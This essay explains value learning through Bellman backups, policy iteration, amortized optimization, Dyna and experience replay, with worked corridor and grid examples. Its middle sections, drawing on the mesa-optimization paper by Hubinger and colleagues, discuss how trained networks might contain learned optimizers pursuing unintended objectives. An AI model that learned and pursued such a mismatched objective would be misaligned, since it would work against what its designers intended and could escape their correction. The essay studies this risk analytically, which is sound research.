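# Value learning by Bellman backups as search done in advance, and what it means for mesa-optimization

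## Stored values, search and learned optimizers

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from rewards how to act. Such an agent can choose an action in two ways. One is to search, as a traditional chess program does. Before each move, the program builds a tree of its own possible moves, the replies to them, and its answers to those replies, down to some depth. It then plays the first move on the path to the best result. The other way is to keep a table, or a neural network in place of a table, that gives a number for every action in every situation, and to take the action with the highest number. This takes very little computation at the moment of acting.

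Training computes the stored values, and a standard way to do so is to work backwards from later situations to earlier ones, much as a tree search passes results back to its root. This is the basis for the argument that learning values is search done in advance, with the results stored in the model's weights. If that is right, a model that has these results has less need to search for itself. This matters for AI safety because a model that does search for itself might search for the wrong thing.

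### States, values and backups

A delivery robot has one parcel to deliver in a small building. Its *state* is its location: the lobby, the lift, or the landing outside an upstairs office. In each state it has two *actions*. From the lobby it can leave the parcel in the mailroom, which earns a *reward* of 2 and ends the task, or it can enter the lift. From the lift it can ride up to the landing or go back to the lobby. From the landing it can hand over the parcel, which earns 10 and ends the task, or return to the lift. Every other move earns nothing. The *discount*, written γ and set here at 0.9, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so a reward of 10 earned two steps from now counts as 8.1.

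A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state. The *value* of a state, V, is the discounted future reward that the agent can expect from that state by following a given policy. Q is the discounted future reward that the agent can expect if it takes a particular action in a state and then follows the policy. Under the best policy, Q(lobby, mailroom) is 2 and Q(lobby, lift) is 8.1, so the robot should take the lift, and V(lobby) is 8.1.

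Values under the best policy obey a rule that links each state to the states after it, the Bellman optimality equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

Here R(s,a) is the expected immediate reward, and P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. In the robot's building, each action leads to one certain state, so the sum has one term. For the lobby, the equation gives the larger of 2 and 0.9 × 9, which is 8.1.

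A *Bellman backup* computes the right-hand side of the equation using the current estimates of V and writes the result into V(s). A *sweep* performs one backup for every state. With a discount below 1, repeated sweeps bring the estimates to the true values from any starting point, even though each sweep builds estimates from other estimates, which is called *bootstrapping*. Once V is correct, the agent can act optimally by looking only one step ahead. With a correct Q, it doesn't need to look ahead at all or know where the lift goes.

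*Policy iteration* reaches the same place by alternating two steps. Evaluation works out the value of the current policy π in every state:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = R(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\, V^{\pi}(s')$$

Improvement then makes the policy greedy with respect to those values:

$$\pi'(s) = \arg\max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\pi}(s') \Big]$$

The robot starts with a poor policy. It uses the mailroom when it is in the lobby, goes back to the lobby when it is in the lift, and hands the parcel over when it is on the landing.

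| Round | V(lobby) | V(lift) | V(landing) | Change that improvement makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 | 10 | In the lift, ride up |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 10 | In the lobby, take the lift |
| 3 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 | None |

In round 1 the lift still looks worse than the mailroom from the lobby (0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62, compared with 2). The lobby decision changes only after the lift's own value has risen. The new policy is never worse than the old one in any state, and there are only finitely many policies, so the process must stop at a best one. Evaluation doesn't have to run to the end each time. If it is limited to a single sweep per round, the two steps merge into the repeated Bellman backup, called value iteration.

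### Planning at the moment of acting, and before it

Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways to use a model, which is anything that predicts what an action will lead to. Decision-time planning chooses one action for the current state and usually discards its intermediate values. A robot plans this way if it works through its options from the lobby, finds the 8.1, enters the lift and then starts the whole calculation again. Background planning improves a stored value function for many states at once, well before the agent needs it. An example is computing the table above overnight so that the robot can look up its moves in the morning. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, similarly distinguish planning, which keeps a local solution around the current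 state, from learning, which keeps a global one.

Decision-time planning and background planning both take a model and a policy and return a better policy. Alver and Precup treat decision-time planning as policy iteration focused on the current state. Trying each action and then following a fixed policy amounts to one round of policy iteration, and exhaustive search amounts to repeating it until the policy stops changing. They treat background planning as value iteration over the states the planner samples.

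Alver and Precup find that background planning does better than decision-time planning in the classical versions, which use tables. This is not very surprising, because the background method in that comparison runs to convergence while the decision-time method makes only one round of improvement. In the modern versions, decision-time planning does as well or better. One reason they give is that it can still improve on the stored policy at test time. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which counts the game-playing program MuZero among the decision-time planners, also lists adaptation to unexpected situations as an advantage of decision-time planning. For example, if the lift breaks down, a robot that searches with an up-to-date model finds that route closed and uses the mailroom, while a robot that relies on last night's table still drives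 to the lift.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deliberately excludes background planning from its characterization of planning. An agent trained only by background planning might therefore not plan at all, in that paper's sense, once training is over.

### Paying for the search once

*Amortization* means training a function once so that it can then approximate the solutions to many problems with little computation. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, describes a family of problems, one for each context x, where each problem is to find the y that minimizes some objective f(y; x). Instead of solving every problem from scratch, one trains a model to predict the solution from x. In control, x is the state, y is the action and f is minus Q, so an ordinary policy network is an amortized optimizer. In an example with a model of handwritten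 digits, the trained predictor took 0.4 milliseconds on a batch of 1,024 problems, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds.

Amos also distinguishes fully amortized models, which never evaluate the objective when they produce an answer, from semi-amortized models, which do evaluate it and typically improve their answer over several iterations. Full amortization tends to work best when the solutions are predictable, the space of answers is fairly small and the range of contexts is not too wide. Chess solutions are hard to predict, since moving one pawn by one square can change the best move completely.

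Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* applies the distinction to AI safety. It classifies Q-learning, which learns Q by backups from experience, as amortized. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which selectively explores promising sequences of actions and averages the results back to the root, is classified as direct. The essay also notes that learning a mapping from problems to solutions requires solutions to learn from. Reinforcement learning doesn't provide them, so training has to generate its own targets.

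### Where the targets come from

It can do so in at least three ways, which discussions of "search done in training" often run together.

With *bootstrapped values*, the target for one state comes from the current estimate for the next. If the robot has just moved from the lobby to the lift, and its network's estimate for the lift is 1.8, the target for Q(lobby, lift) is 0.9 × 1.8, or 1.62. This target is badly wrong, but it is available after a single step and rises as the estimate for the lift rises. This is the Bellman backup, with one observed transition in place of the sum over possible ones.

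*Final outcomes* can serve as targets only once the robot has finished the task. The target is then the discounted reward it collected, which is 8.1 if it went up and handed the parcel over, and 1.62 if it entered the lift but went back and used the mailroom. This target contains no maximum over actions. It measures what the policy did, even if a better option was available, so any improvement has to come from a separate step that changes the policy.

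The remaining option is to run a search from a state and train the network to reproduce its answer, which is a form of distillation. In the version that *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) calls Expert Iteration, a tree search is the expert, a network is the apprentice, and the improved apprentice guides the next round of search. The expert's strength limits how much the apprentice can gain in a round, though the apprentice may fall short of that limit. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) classes the scheme as approximate policy iteration in which the improvement step looks several moves ahead instead of one. The same loop appears in current work on language models. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes search as computation on the current state, and training the apprentice as the way to extend the gains to later states.

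A single system can mix these signals. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, trains its policy on the moves that a tree search prefers and its value estimate on who won the game. Neither training target is strictly a Bellman backup. A strong network trained this way is good evidence that weights can absorb the results of a search, but weaker evidence about what bootstrapping can do without a search to copy.

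### Optimizers that training finds

The safety side of the argument uses terms from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or similar candidates for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the optimizing was done by the person who designed it.

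The *base optimizer* is the training process, usually some form of gradient descent, which searches over possible weights for a model that does well on the base objective (in reinforcement learning, generally the expected reward). Sometimes the model it finds is itself an optimizer, which Hubinger and colleagues call a *mesa-optimizer*, from a Greek word for "below". The objective this model uses in its own search is its *mesa-objective*. The mesa-objective is whatever happened to produce good performance in training, unlike the base objective, which programmers write.

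A learned optimizer worries people because it could arise in a system that its programmers never meant to be an optimizer, and could pursue its objective to extremes they never intended. The objective could also be wrong in a way that training does not reveal. For example, an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door was red may have learned to seek red things instead.

On these definitions, the robot's table is not an optimizer. It is a list of numbers produced by policy iteration, which was an optimizer but has finished running. Hubinger and colleagues state that a tabular model, which learns the output for each input independently, will never be a mesa-optimizer. A tree search is an optimizer, but it is not a mesa-optimizer if programmers wrote it. A large neural network is harder to classify, because whether it optimizes depends on the algorithm inside it, which cannot be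 determined from good behavior alone.

### Three claims in one argument

"Value learning is search done in advance, so it is safer" packs together three claims:

1. (Equivalence) Bellman backups perform the same computation as search.
2. (Storage) Weights can hold the result well enough that the agent need not search when it acts.
3. (Risk) Training of this kind therefore produces fewer mesa-optimizers.

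Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. The equivalence is mathematical, so it holds even for tables too large to build. Backgammon has around 10²⁰ positions, and at a million backups a second, one sweep through them would take about three million years. A network therefore has to estimate the values of most positions from their resemblance to others. Where the resemblance misleads, the stored values are wrong even though the theory of backups is sound, and a search during play can still find a better move.

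A chess program's network may play well without tree search because its layers carry out a search of their own, so good play alone doesn't show that the network relies on stored values. Hubinger and colleagues mention TreeQN, a Q-learning agent whose designers built a tree search into the computation of Q, and they suggest that an ordinary Q-learning network with enough capacity could learn something similar. Such an agent could get every one of its training targets from Bellman backups and still be an optimizer internally. This is arguably a failure of storage, since the weights would hold a procedure for finding answers rather than the answers, but counting wins would not show which of the two the weights hold.

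The claims therefore need different evidence. Equivalence can be checked by hand in a small maze. Testing the storage claim requires a trained network that plays with its search switched off. Testing the risk claim requires looking inside the network, and even a clear finding in one network is only partial evidence, because "fewer" compares one kind of training with another.

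## Value iteration in a corridor and a grid

A corridor has five cells in a row, numbered 1 to 5 from the left. An agent can move left or right, and a move left from cell 1 leaves it in cell 1. Entering cell 5 earns a reward of 1 and ends the task, and every other move earns 0. The discount factor is 0.9, and every value starts at 0.

In the first sweep only cell 4 changes, because it is the only cell from which one move earns the reward. Its value becomes 1. In the second sweep the value of cell 3 becomes 0.9 × 1, because cell 3 is one move from a cell worth 1. The values go on spreading back from the goal, one cell per sweep:

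| Sweeps done | V(1) | V(2) | V(3) | V(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Each sweep here reads only the values from the previous sweep. A program that overwrites values as it goes would finish in one sweep working from right to left, but would still need four working from left to right. The order affects only the speed. Pham and Dam (2026) state in *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* that backups converge to the true values in any order, as long as every state keeps being updated.

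Suppose the agent has no table and searches instead. From cell 1 there are 16 sequences of four moves, and only one of them, four moves right, reaches cell 5. The reward comes on the fourth move, so it is discounted to 0.9³, or 0.729. All the other sequences are worth 0, so the agent moves right. An agent with the table from three sweeps needs to look only one step ahead. Moving right is worth 0.9 × 0.81, which is the same 0.729, and moving left is worth 0. With a table from only two sweeps, or a search of depth 3, both moves from cell 1 are worth 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer either.

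### Why the table and the search agree

Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond the One-Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning*, state the general rule. An *h-step greedy* policy on V looks for the best plan of h moves, counting the rewards along the way and adding the stored value V of the state where the plan stops. It then makes the first move of that plan. Let T stand for one sweep, so that TV is the table after one sweep of V and T^{h−1}V is the table after h−1 sweeps. The rule is that an h-step greedy policy on V is a one-step greedy policy on T^{h−1}V:

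$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_{h-1}} \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{h-1}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)+\gamma^h V(s_h)\Big] = \max_{a_0}\Big[R(s_0,a_0)+\gamma\sum_{s_1}P(s_1\mid s_0,a_0)\,(T^{h-1}V)(s_1)\Big]$$

In the corridor h was 4 and V was 0 everywhere.

We can show this by working up from the bottom of the search tree. With one move left, the agent's best score from a state s is the maximum over its moves of the immediate reward plus the discounted V of the next state. That is the definition of a Bellman backup, so the best score is (TV)(s). With two moves left, the agent collects a reward and reaches a state worth TV, so its best score is a backup of TV, or T²V. Continuing upwards, each state just below the root is worth T^{h−1}V, and the agent at the root picks the best move using those values.

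The argument relies on rewards adding up. The reward already collected doesn't change which continuation is best, so the search can take the maximum separately at each level of the tree. If moves have random results, the search must also choose a next move for each state the agent might land in, because a search over fixed sequences of moves would do worse than the table.

Sweeps also shrink errors at a known rate. If two tables differ by at most d in any state, their scores for any given action differ by at most γd, because a backup multiplies the stored values by γ. Their best scores therefore also differ by at most γd, and after h sweeps the tables differ by at most γ^h d. A sweep leaves the table of true values unchanged, so comparing another table with it shows that h sweeps cut the largest error to at most γ^h of its starting size. In the corridor, the largest error starts at 1, falls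 to 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 over the first three sweeps, matching the bound, and drops to zero with the fourth.

Shrinking the error by a factor of γ^h can be slow. Guaranteeing a hundredfold reduction takes 44 sweeps with a discount of 0.9 and 459 with 0.99. The number of sweeps does not depend on the number of states, but each sweep takes more computation when there are more states. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same scaling for value iteration and policy iteration, in which the number of rounds grows roughly with 1/(1−γ).

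Efroni and colleagues extend the result to policy iteration. If the improvement step looks h moves ahead instead of one, each round multiplies the gap between the current policy's value and the best value by at most γ^h. Deeper search means fewer rounds, but each round takes more computation. With unlimited depth, one round is enough because the search solves the whole problem.

This guarantee fails for one natural way of updating the table, which is to search several moves ahead, make the recommended move, and then update the current state from the old table entry for the next state. *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2019) shows that this can make the table worse. In its four-state example, with a discount of 0.9 and a search of depth 2, one such update multiplies the worst error by 1.71. The search has already computed better values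 for the states one move ahead, and using those values in the update restores the factor of γ^h. To store what a search found, a program therefore has to store the search's values as well as its choice of move.

### Counting the work

The corridor is too small for the amount of computation to matter. Suppose instead that an agent with four actions starts in one corner of a 10 × 10 grid and the goal is in the opposite corner, 18 moves away. A naive tree search tries all four actions at every step to depth 18, which makes 4¹⁸ paths, about 69 billion, of which only 48,620 reach the goal. The identity implies that 17 sweeps and one greedy step find the same first move. Each sweep evaluates four actions in each of 100 cells, so 17 sweeps take 6,800 evaluations, about ten million times fewer than the number of paths.

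This comparison is unfair to search, because the tree is enormous only when every route to a cell is treated as a new situation. Moving right and then down leads to the same cell as moving down and then right, yet the naive search evaluates everything beyond that cell twice. A search that records which cells it has visited needs to expand each one only once, for at most 400 evaluations. That is fewer than in the 17 sweeps, which mostly update cells whose values don't change. Backing up the cells in order of their distance from the goal would also take about 400. The exponential saving therefore comes from solving shared subproblems once, which a search can do as well as a table. Efroni and colleagues point out in a 2019 paper that, more generally, the computation needed for an h-step greedy policy grows only linearly with h using dynamic programming, but in general exponentially using tree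 search.

Reusing the table also saves computation. After the sweeps, it gives the right move from every cell. An agent that runs a new search before each of its 18 moves could need up to 7,200 evaluations for a single trip, even if each search stores and reuses its own results, and would have to search again on the next trip.

Hatch and Boots (2021), in *The Value of Planning for Infinite-Horizon Model Predictive Control*, point out that Bellman backups on a graph find shortest paths, as route planners do. A planner that works backwards from the goal produces a tree of paths, with the remaining distance marked at every node. Keeping the whole tree therefore gives an approximate value function. Hatch and Boots give the tree to a robot's controller, which looks a short way ahead and reads off the remaining distance from there. If something pushes the robot off its path, it can use a different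 part of the tree without planning again. It is hard to classify the robot as either searching or using stored values, because it does both. The two fit together because the stored values are the results of search done in advance.

### One round from a random policy

Policy iteration can solve the corridor in one round, starting from a policy that moves left or right with equal probability. Under this policy, the value of cell 3, for example, is 0.45 × V(2) + 0.45 × V(4), and each of the other cells has a similar equation. The solution is 0.27, 0.34, 0.47 and 0.71 for cells 1 to 4. These numbers are much lower than the true values, but they rise towards the goal, so the greedy policy moves right in every cell, which is the best policy.

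The single round takes a little more computation than it seems to, because evaluating the random policy exactly means following its consequences indefinitely. This evaluation carries information about the reward back to cell 1, while the improvement step looks only one move ahead.

This is common. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, built complete tables of states, rewards and transitions for 155 deterministic problems from Atari games, the Procgen game collection and small grid worlds. In 104 of them, about two-thirds, acting greedily on the random policy's Q-values was optimal. In their tests, PPO, a popular deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, found an optimal policy in 80 of those 104 problems and in only 15 of the other 51.

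When one round isn't enough, a few backups before the greedy step are often sufficient. Laidlaw and colleagues call a problem *k-QVI-solvable* if k−1 sweeps of value iteration, starting from the random policy's Q-values, make the greedy policy optimal. The corridor needs no sweeps, so it has k = 1. By the identity, acting greedily after those k−1 sweeps is the same as searching k moves ahead and scoring the last states by how well random play does from there.

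The *effective horizon* combines this depth with the difficulty of estimating the values from experience:

$$H = \min_k \big(k + \log_A m_k\big)$$

Here A is the number of actions, and m_k is the number of random playouts an algorithm needs after each sequence of k moves to have at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. (*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* uses H's name for 1/(1−γ), a different quantity.) The experience required grows as A^H, whereas the worst case grows as A^T, where T is the task's full length. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, H is at most 10.2. The worst-case bound is about 10²⁵ steps of experience, but PPO needed fewer than 1.5 million. Across the whole collection, bounds based on H had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the experience PPO needed, compared with 0.69 for the best earlier bound.

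The second term in H matters because a problem can have k = 1 and still be too hard to solve in practice. Suppose the trip across the 10 × 10 grid must end after 18 moves. An exact calculation finds a tiny positive value for each useful first move and zero for the others, so one greedy round solves the problem. But an agent that must estimate those values by playing at random will reach the goal only about once in 1.4 million attempts. Laidlaw and colleagues give the extreme case, in which exactly one sequence of actions earns a reward. One round with exact values solves it, yet its effective horizon is about as long as the task.

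In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues added randomness to the same 155 problems by giving each action a 25% chance of repeating the previous one. Acting greedily on the random policy's values still earned at least 95% of the best possible return in more than half of them, and two to five steps of lookahead were enough in many of the others. They also built an algorithm, SQIRL, that explores only at random and then performs a few approximate backups. It did as well as PPO and DQN, a deep version of Q-learning, in 85% of the problems that both could solve, and never succeeded where both failed. Much of what deep reinforcement learning achieves on these benchmarks may therefore amount to shallow lookahead on the values of random play.

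Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, give a small example where one round of improvement chooses the wrong path. A runner chooses between a ridge trail and a forest trail, each of which later forks. On the ridge, one branch leads to a certain reward of 1 and the other ends in a chasm and earns nothing. In the forest, both branches give a 3/4 chance of the reward. For a runner who chooses at random, the ridge is worth 1/2 and the forest 3/4, so the greedy policy takes the forest. But the same round also makes the runner choose the rewarding branch on the ridge, so the ridge is worth 1 in the next evaluation and the second round switches to it. A search of depth 2 would have chosen the ridge immediately.

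The first evaluation assumes the runner will keep choosing at random, which stops being true as soon as the policy improves. Karwowski and Douglas call this kind of mismatch between a policy and its own future behavior *incoherence*. In 140 small random problems, they found that incoherence correlated only weakly with the effective horizon (0.24).

The example no longer works if the forest's 3/4 is changed to 1 or 0. In *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) prove that one round of greedy improvement on the random policy always gives an optimal policy if each move has only one possible result, no two routes lead to the same state, and the only reward is a fixed one for success at the end. An action's value is then proportional to the chance that random play succeeds after it, so any action with a value above zero keeps success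 possible. The greedy policy picks such an action whenever there is one.

A language model answering a math question fits this description, since each token it writes adds to one growing text and the final answer is right or wrong. A training method that He and colleagues built on the theorem raised first-attempt scores on competition problems by 8.2 points over standard methods. This is encouraging but doesn't test the theorem directly, because nobody can compute the exact values of random text and the method estimates them with a pretrained model.

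### Moving the reward

Stored values go out of date when the reward moves. Suppose the corridor's reward is now at the left end, so that entering cell 1 earns 1, entering cell 5 earns nothing, and entering either cell ends the task. The agent starts in cell 3 with the old table.

If the agent has stored Q-values, it walks to the right end and earns nothing. If it has stored V and looks one step ahead using the new rewards, it walks back and forth between cells 3 and 4 forever. In cell 3, moving right looks better than moving left (0.9 × 1 against 0.9 × 0.81), but in cell 4, moving right earns nothing, so the agent turns back. A search of depth 2 with the new rewards immediately finds the solution of moving left twice.

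One new sweep corrects this whole table. Longer corridors take more sweeps, because neighboring states with high old values are updated from each other, so those values fall by only a tenth per sweep. With 25 cells, it takes 21 sweeps to correct every value. Pham and Dam describe the same limit for methods that back up one state at a time, starting where the values are most out of date. After K backups, a change can have affected only states within K steps of it.

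van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, turned this situation into a test. Their grid world had an exit at each end, worth 4 and 2. After the agents had learned this, the experimenters cut the 4 to a 1 and let the agents experience only the area around that exit. They then tested whether agents that started near the middle would go to the other exit. Q-learning had to learn much of the task again. An agent that learned a model and ran full value iteration on it went the right way from the very first test. That agent used stored values too, so the harm comes from failing to recompute them when the world changes.

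Searching before each move doesn't guarantee success either. Van Seijen and colleagues found that MuZero, which searches with a learned model, did not adapt well to such a change. One possible reason follows from the identity. An h-step search on an old table is equivalent to only h−1 new sweeps, so if the change is beyond the search's range, the agent still chooses its move using the old values. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) offers the related explanation that MuZero updates its values only for states it visits.

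Three simple planners learned the original task about equally well, but only one adapted to the change. Its model predicted one step ahead, and it backed up states chosen at random from the whole grid. A planner that backed up only its current state failed. So did one whose model predicted two steps ahead, because its predictions were based on how the agent had behaved before the change. The planners that failed mostly walked back and forth, like the agent in the corridor. PlaNet and DreamerV2, two deep-learning systems that learn models of their environment, also adapted poorly. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) later got DreamerV2 to adapt by changing how it discards old experience.

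The agent could instead store something that does not depend on the rewards, such as the *successor representation*, which records how often it can expect to visit each state in future, with later visits discounted. *Reward Bases* notes that an agent can combine these expected visit counts with new rewards to get new values at once. However, the counts depend on the old policy. In the corridor, that policy always moves right and never enters cell 1, so the new values would all be 0. These values would be correct for an agent that keeps moving right, but not much use to one that needs to know where else to go.

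### What the identity requires

The identity is exact if the agent knows the model, the sweeps cover every state the search could reach, and the table stores each result without error.

The first assumption holds in chess and other games with known rules. It usually fails for a robot, which has to learn what its actions do or work from samples of experience, as in Dyna and experience replay. An error in the model harms a search and a sweep alike.

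Full sweeps are infeasible in problems as large as backgammon, so methods like the one in *Planning by Prioritized Sweeping with Small Backups* (2013) limit the number of backups per step. States that never get a backup keep their initial values. Search has an advantage here because it evaluates states that the agent could reach in the next few moves.

Search adds nothing if the stored values are exact, but a neural network that replaces the table does not store them exactly. The contraction factor γ shows how much search can then help. If the stored values are wrong by at most ε, searching h moves ahead has the effect of h−1 further backups and reduces the error to at most γ^{h−1}ε. With a discount of 0.9 and a depth of 18, this bound is about a sixth of ε.

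Chess meets only the first of the three conditions. Chess programs also usually count a late win as equal to an early one, which makes γ equal to 1, so the bound does not guarantee an improvement at any depth. We therefore need experiments to find out how much a tree search adds to a chess network's stored values.

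## Dyna and experience replay

A robot that starts work in an unfamiliar building has no model of it, so it can't run full sweeps. But it can remember what each move led to, and do backups on those memories whenever it has time.

Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, describes agents that work this way, under the name Dyna. One version, Dyna-Q, repeats four steps:

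1. Act: in state s, take an action a, usually the one with the highest Q, and observe the reward r and the next state s′.
2. Update: move Q(s,a) part of the way towards r plus the discounted value of the best action in s′.
3. Learn the model: record that a in s led to r and s′.
4. Plan: pick a state and an action, look up what the model predicts, and update Q as if the agent had really made the move. Do this k times, then go back to step 1.

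Sutton calls step 4 relaxation planning. Like the sweeps in the corridor, these one-move updates together do the work of a deep search.

Sutton tried the idea in a 6-by-9 maze with a reward only at the goal, using a version of Dyna that stores a policy and state values instead of Q. With 100 simulated moves for each real one, the agent had usually found the best route by its fourth trip. Halfway through the second trip, an agent without simulated moves had learned only the last step before the goal, while the agent with them already had a policy for much of the maze.

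The five-cell corridor shows how simulated moves reduce the number of trips an agent needs. Suppose the agent walks straight from cell 1 to the reward in cell 5, and each update moves a value all the way to its target. Without simulated moves, the first trip changes only the value of cell 4, and it takes four trips for cell 1 to get a value above zero. With simulated moves, one trip is enough. The agent then needs 12 extra updates on average if it picks at random among its four remembered moves, or three if it works backwards from the goal. In a corridor of 25 cells, it needs 552 on average picking at random, or 23 working backwards.

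*Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* describes learning as "compiling planning results", so that the agent does no planning between perception and action. This directly states the idea that learning values is search done in advance.

The compiled results can reflect only what the model contains. In another experiment, Sutton opened a shortcut in the maze after 3,000 steps. Ordinary Dyna-Q did not find it, because the model that supplied its simulated moves didn't include the shortcut. A version that gave a bonus to actions it had not tried for a long time did find it. The bonus spreads backwards through the simulated updates as any reward would, so the agent plans trips to places it hasn't checked recently. Before the shortcut opened, the agent missed a few rewards because of this exploring.

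### Remembered moves in place of a model

*Experience replay* keeps the loop but drops the learned model. The agent stores each transition (state, action, reward, next state) in a buffer and uses these stored transitions for its extra updates. DQN makes all its updates this way.

In *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) argue that experience replay is a form of planning, although researchers usually class DQN, which uses it, as model-free and therefore not planning. They define planning as using more computation, but no new data, to improve predictions or behavior. They also point out that if a model fits every observed transition perfectly, and the agent queries it only about those transitions, it produces exactly the same updates as the replay buffer. We therefore shouldn't expect an imperfect model used this way to do better.

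The definition is so broad that extra passes over a set of labeled photographs would count as planning, since they improve an image classifier without new data. The equivalence between replay and a model is a better argument for treating replay as planning, because it connects replay to Dyna, whose updates accomplish what a search would.

Van Hasselt and colleagues compared Dyna and experience replay in a small grid world. Both agents estimated Q with a neural network whose input was the 5 × 5 patch of the maze around the agent. One replayed stored transitions, while the other used Dyna-Q with additional networks that predicted the next view, the reward and whether the episode had ended. With more updates per real step, both agents completed 25 episodes in fewer steps, and they improved at a similar rate.

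The larger comparison used 26 Atari games. SimPLe, a system by Kaiser and colleagues, learns to predict the next screen image and trains its policy entirely on predicted play. It had 102,400 real interactions per game, about two hours of play, and drew 15.2 million samples from its model. Van Hasselt and colleagues gave Rainbow DQN, an improved DQN with a replay buffer, 100,000 interactions and 3.2 million replayed samples. Rainbow matched SimPLe's final median score after 70,000 interactions and finished about 25% higher. It did better in 16 of the games according to the appendix scores, although the text says 17. Results on individual games differed widely in both directions. In Pong, Rainbow scored −19.3, barely better than random play, while SimPLe scored 5.2.

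Rainbow's original settings, meant for 50 million interactions, did badly with so little data. The new version made updates four times as often and used 20-step returns, which add up 20 real rewards before using a stored estimate. With 5-step returns, it did much worse, about as well as SimPLe. So the result supports replay over a learned model used in the same role, but it also suggests that relying less on bootstrapping helps.

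### What a model can do that a buffer cannot

An agent can query a model about states and actions it has never tried, so it can search forward from its current state. A replay buffer can't support this, because in any complex environment the current state is probably not in the buffer. Even if it is, the buffer records only what followed the actions the agent took, not what other actions would have led to. In a grid world with four rooms, van Hasselt and colleagues had an agent search to a fixed depth with a learned model and use stored Q-values at the ends of the branches. The agent needed fewer steps to complete 100 episodes when it searched deeper.

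A model can also run backwards, predicting which state and action might have led to a given state. Van Hasselt and colleagues expected this to be safer than running it forwards when the model is inaccurate, because a backward error changes the value of a state that may not exist, whereas a forward error gives a real state a bad value. In the four rooms, the agent learned faster from backward updates than from forward ones, but replay did about as well as backward updates early in training and slightly better later. When 20% of moves went in a random direction, the agent with the forward model never reached the best policy.

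### Which backup to do next

The corridor needed 12 updates in random order and three in the best order, so choosing the order well can save a lot of work. Prioritized sweeping is the standard way to choose it. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* explains that surprising information about one state may change the value of the states that lead to it, so those states should be updated next. The method gives good and bad surprises equal priority.

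Antonov and Dayan (2025), in *Exploring replay*, set out and extend an influential theory that ranks backups by how much they would improve the agent's future rewards. The priority of a backup is the product of two terms:

$$\underbrace{\sum_{b}\big[\pi_{\text{new}}(b\mid s)-\pi_{\text{old}}(b\mid s)\big]\,Q_{\text{new}}(s,b)}_{\text{gain}}\;\times\;\underbrace{\sum_{i\ge 0}\gamma^{i}\,P(s_{t+i}=s)}_{\text{need}}$$

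*Gain* is the extra reward the agent can expect from each visit to state s because the backup changes what it does there. *Need* is the discounted number of visits to s it expects to make, as in the successor representation. Suppose the delivery robot, when in the lobby, values going to the mailroom at 2 and going to the lift at 1.62, and a backup would raise the lift's value to 8.1. The robot would switch to the lift, for a gain of 8.1 − 2 = 6.1. If it expects to be in the lobby once, two steps from now, the need is 0.81 and the priority is 6.1 × 0.81, or about 4.9. A backup that raised the lift's value only to 1.9 would have a priority of zero, because the robot would still choose the mailroom.

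The theory was meant to explain replay in the hippocampus, a brain region where certain cells fire when an animal is in a particular place. When a rat rests or sleeps, these cells often fire in sequences that trace a route through a maze. The theory treats each step of a sequence as a Bellman backup. After an unexpected reward, gain is highest for the place just behind the rat, and each backup moves the high gain one place further back, which produces a reverse sequence. Before a run, need is highest for the places ahead, which produces a forward sequence. Rats on a track do mostly show forward sequences before a run and reverse ones after it.

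Gain also explains why good and bad news affect replay differently. Rats replay more in reverse after a larger reward and less after a smaller one, since learning that a reward has shrunk doesn't help an animal that has nowhere better to go. Learning about a shock does help, because the rat can stay away, and rats do replay the path to a place where they received a shock and then avoid that place. On this account, forward replay, which looks like decision-time search, and reverse replay, which looks like learning, are the same computation done in a different order.

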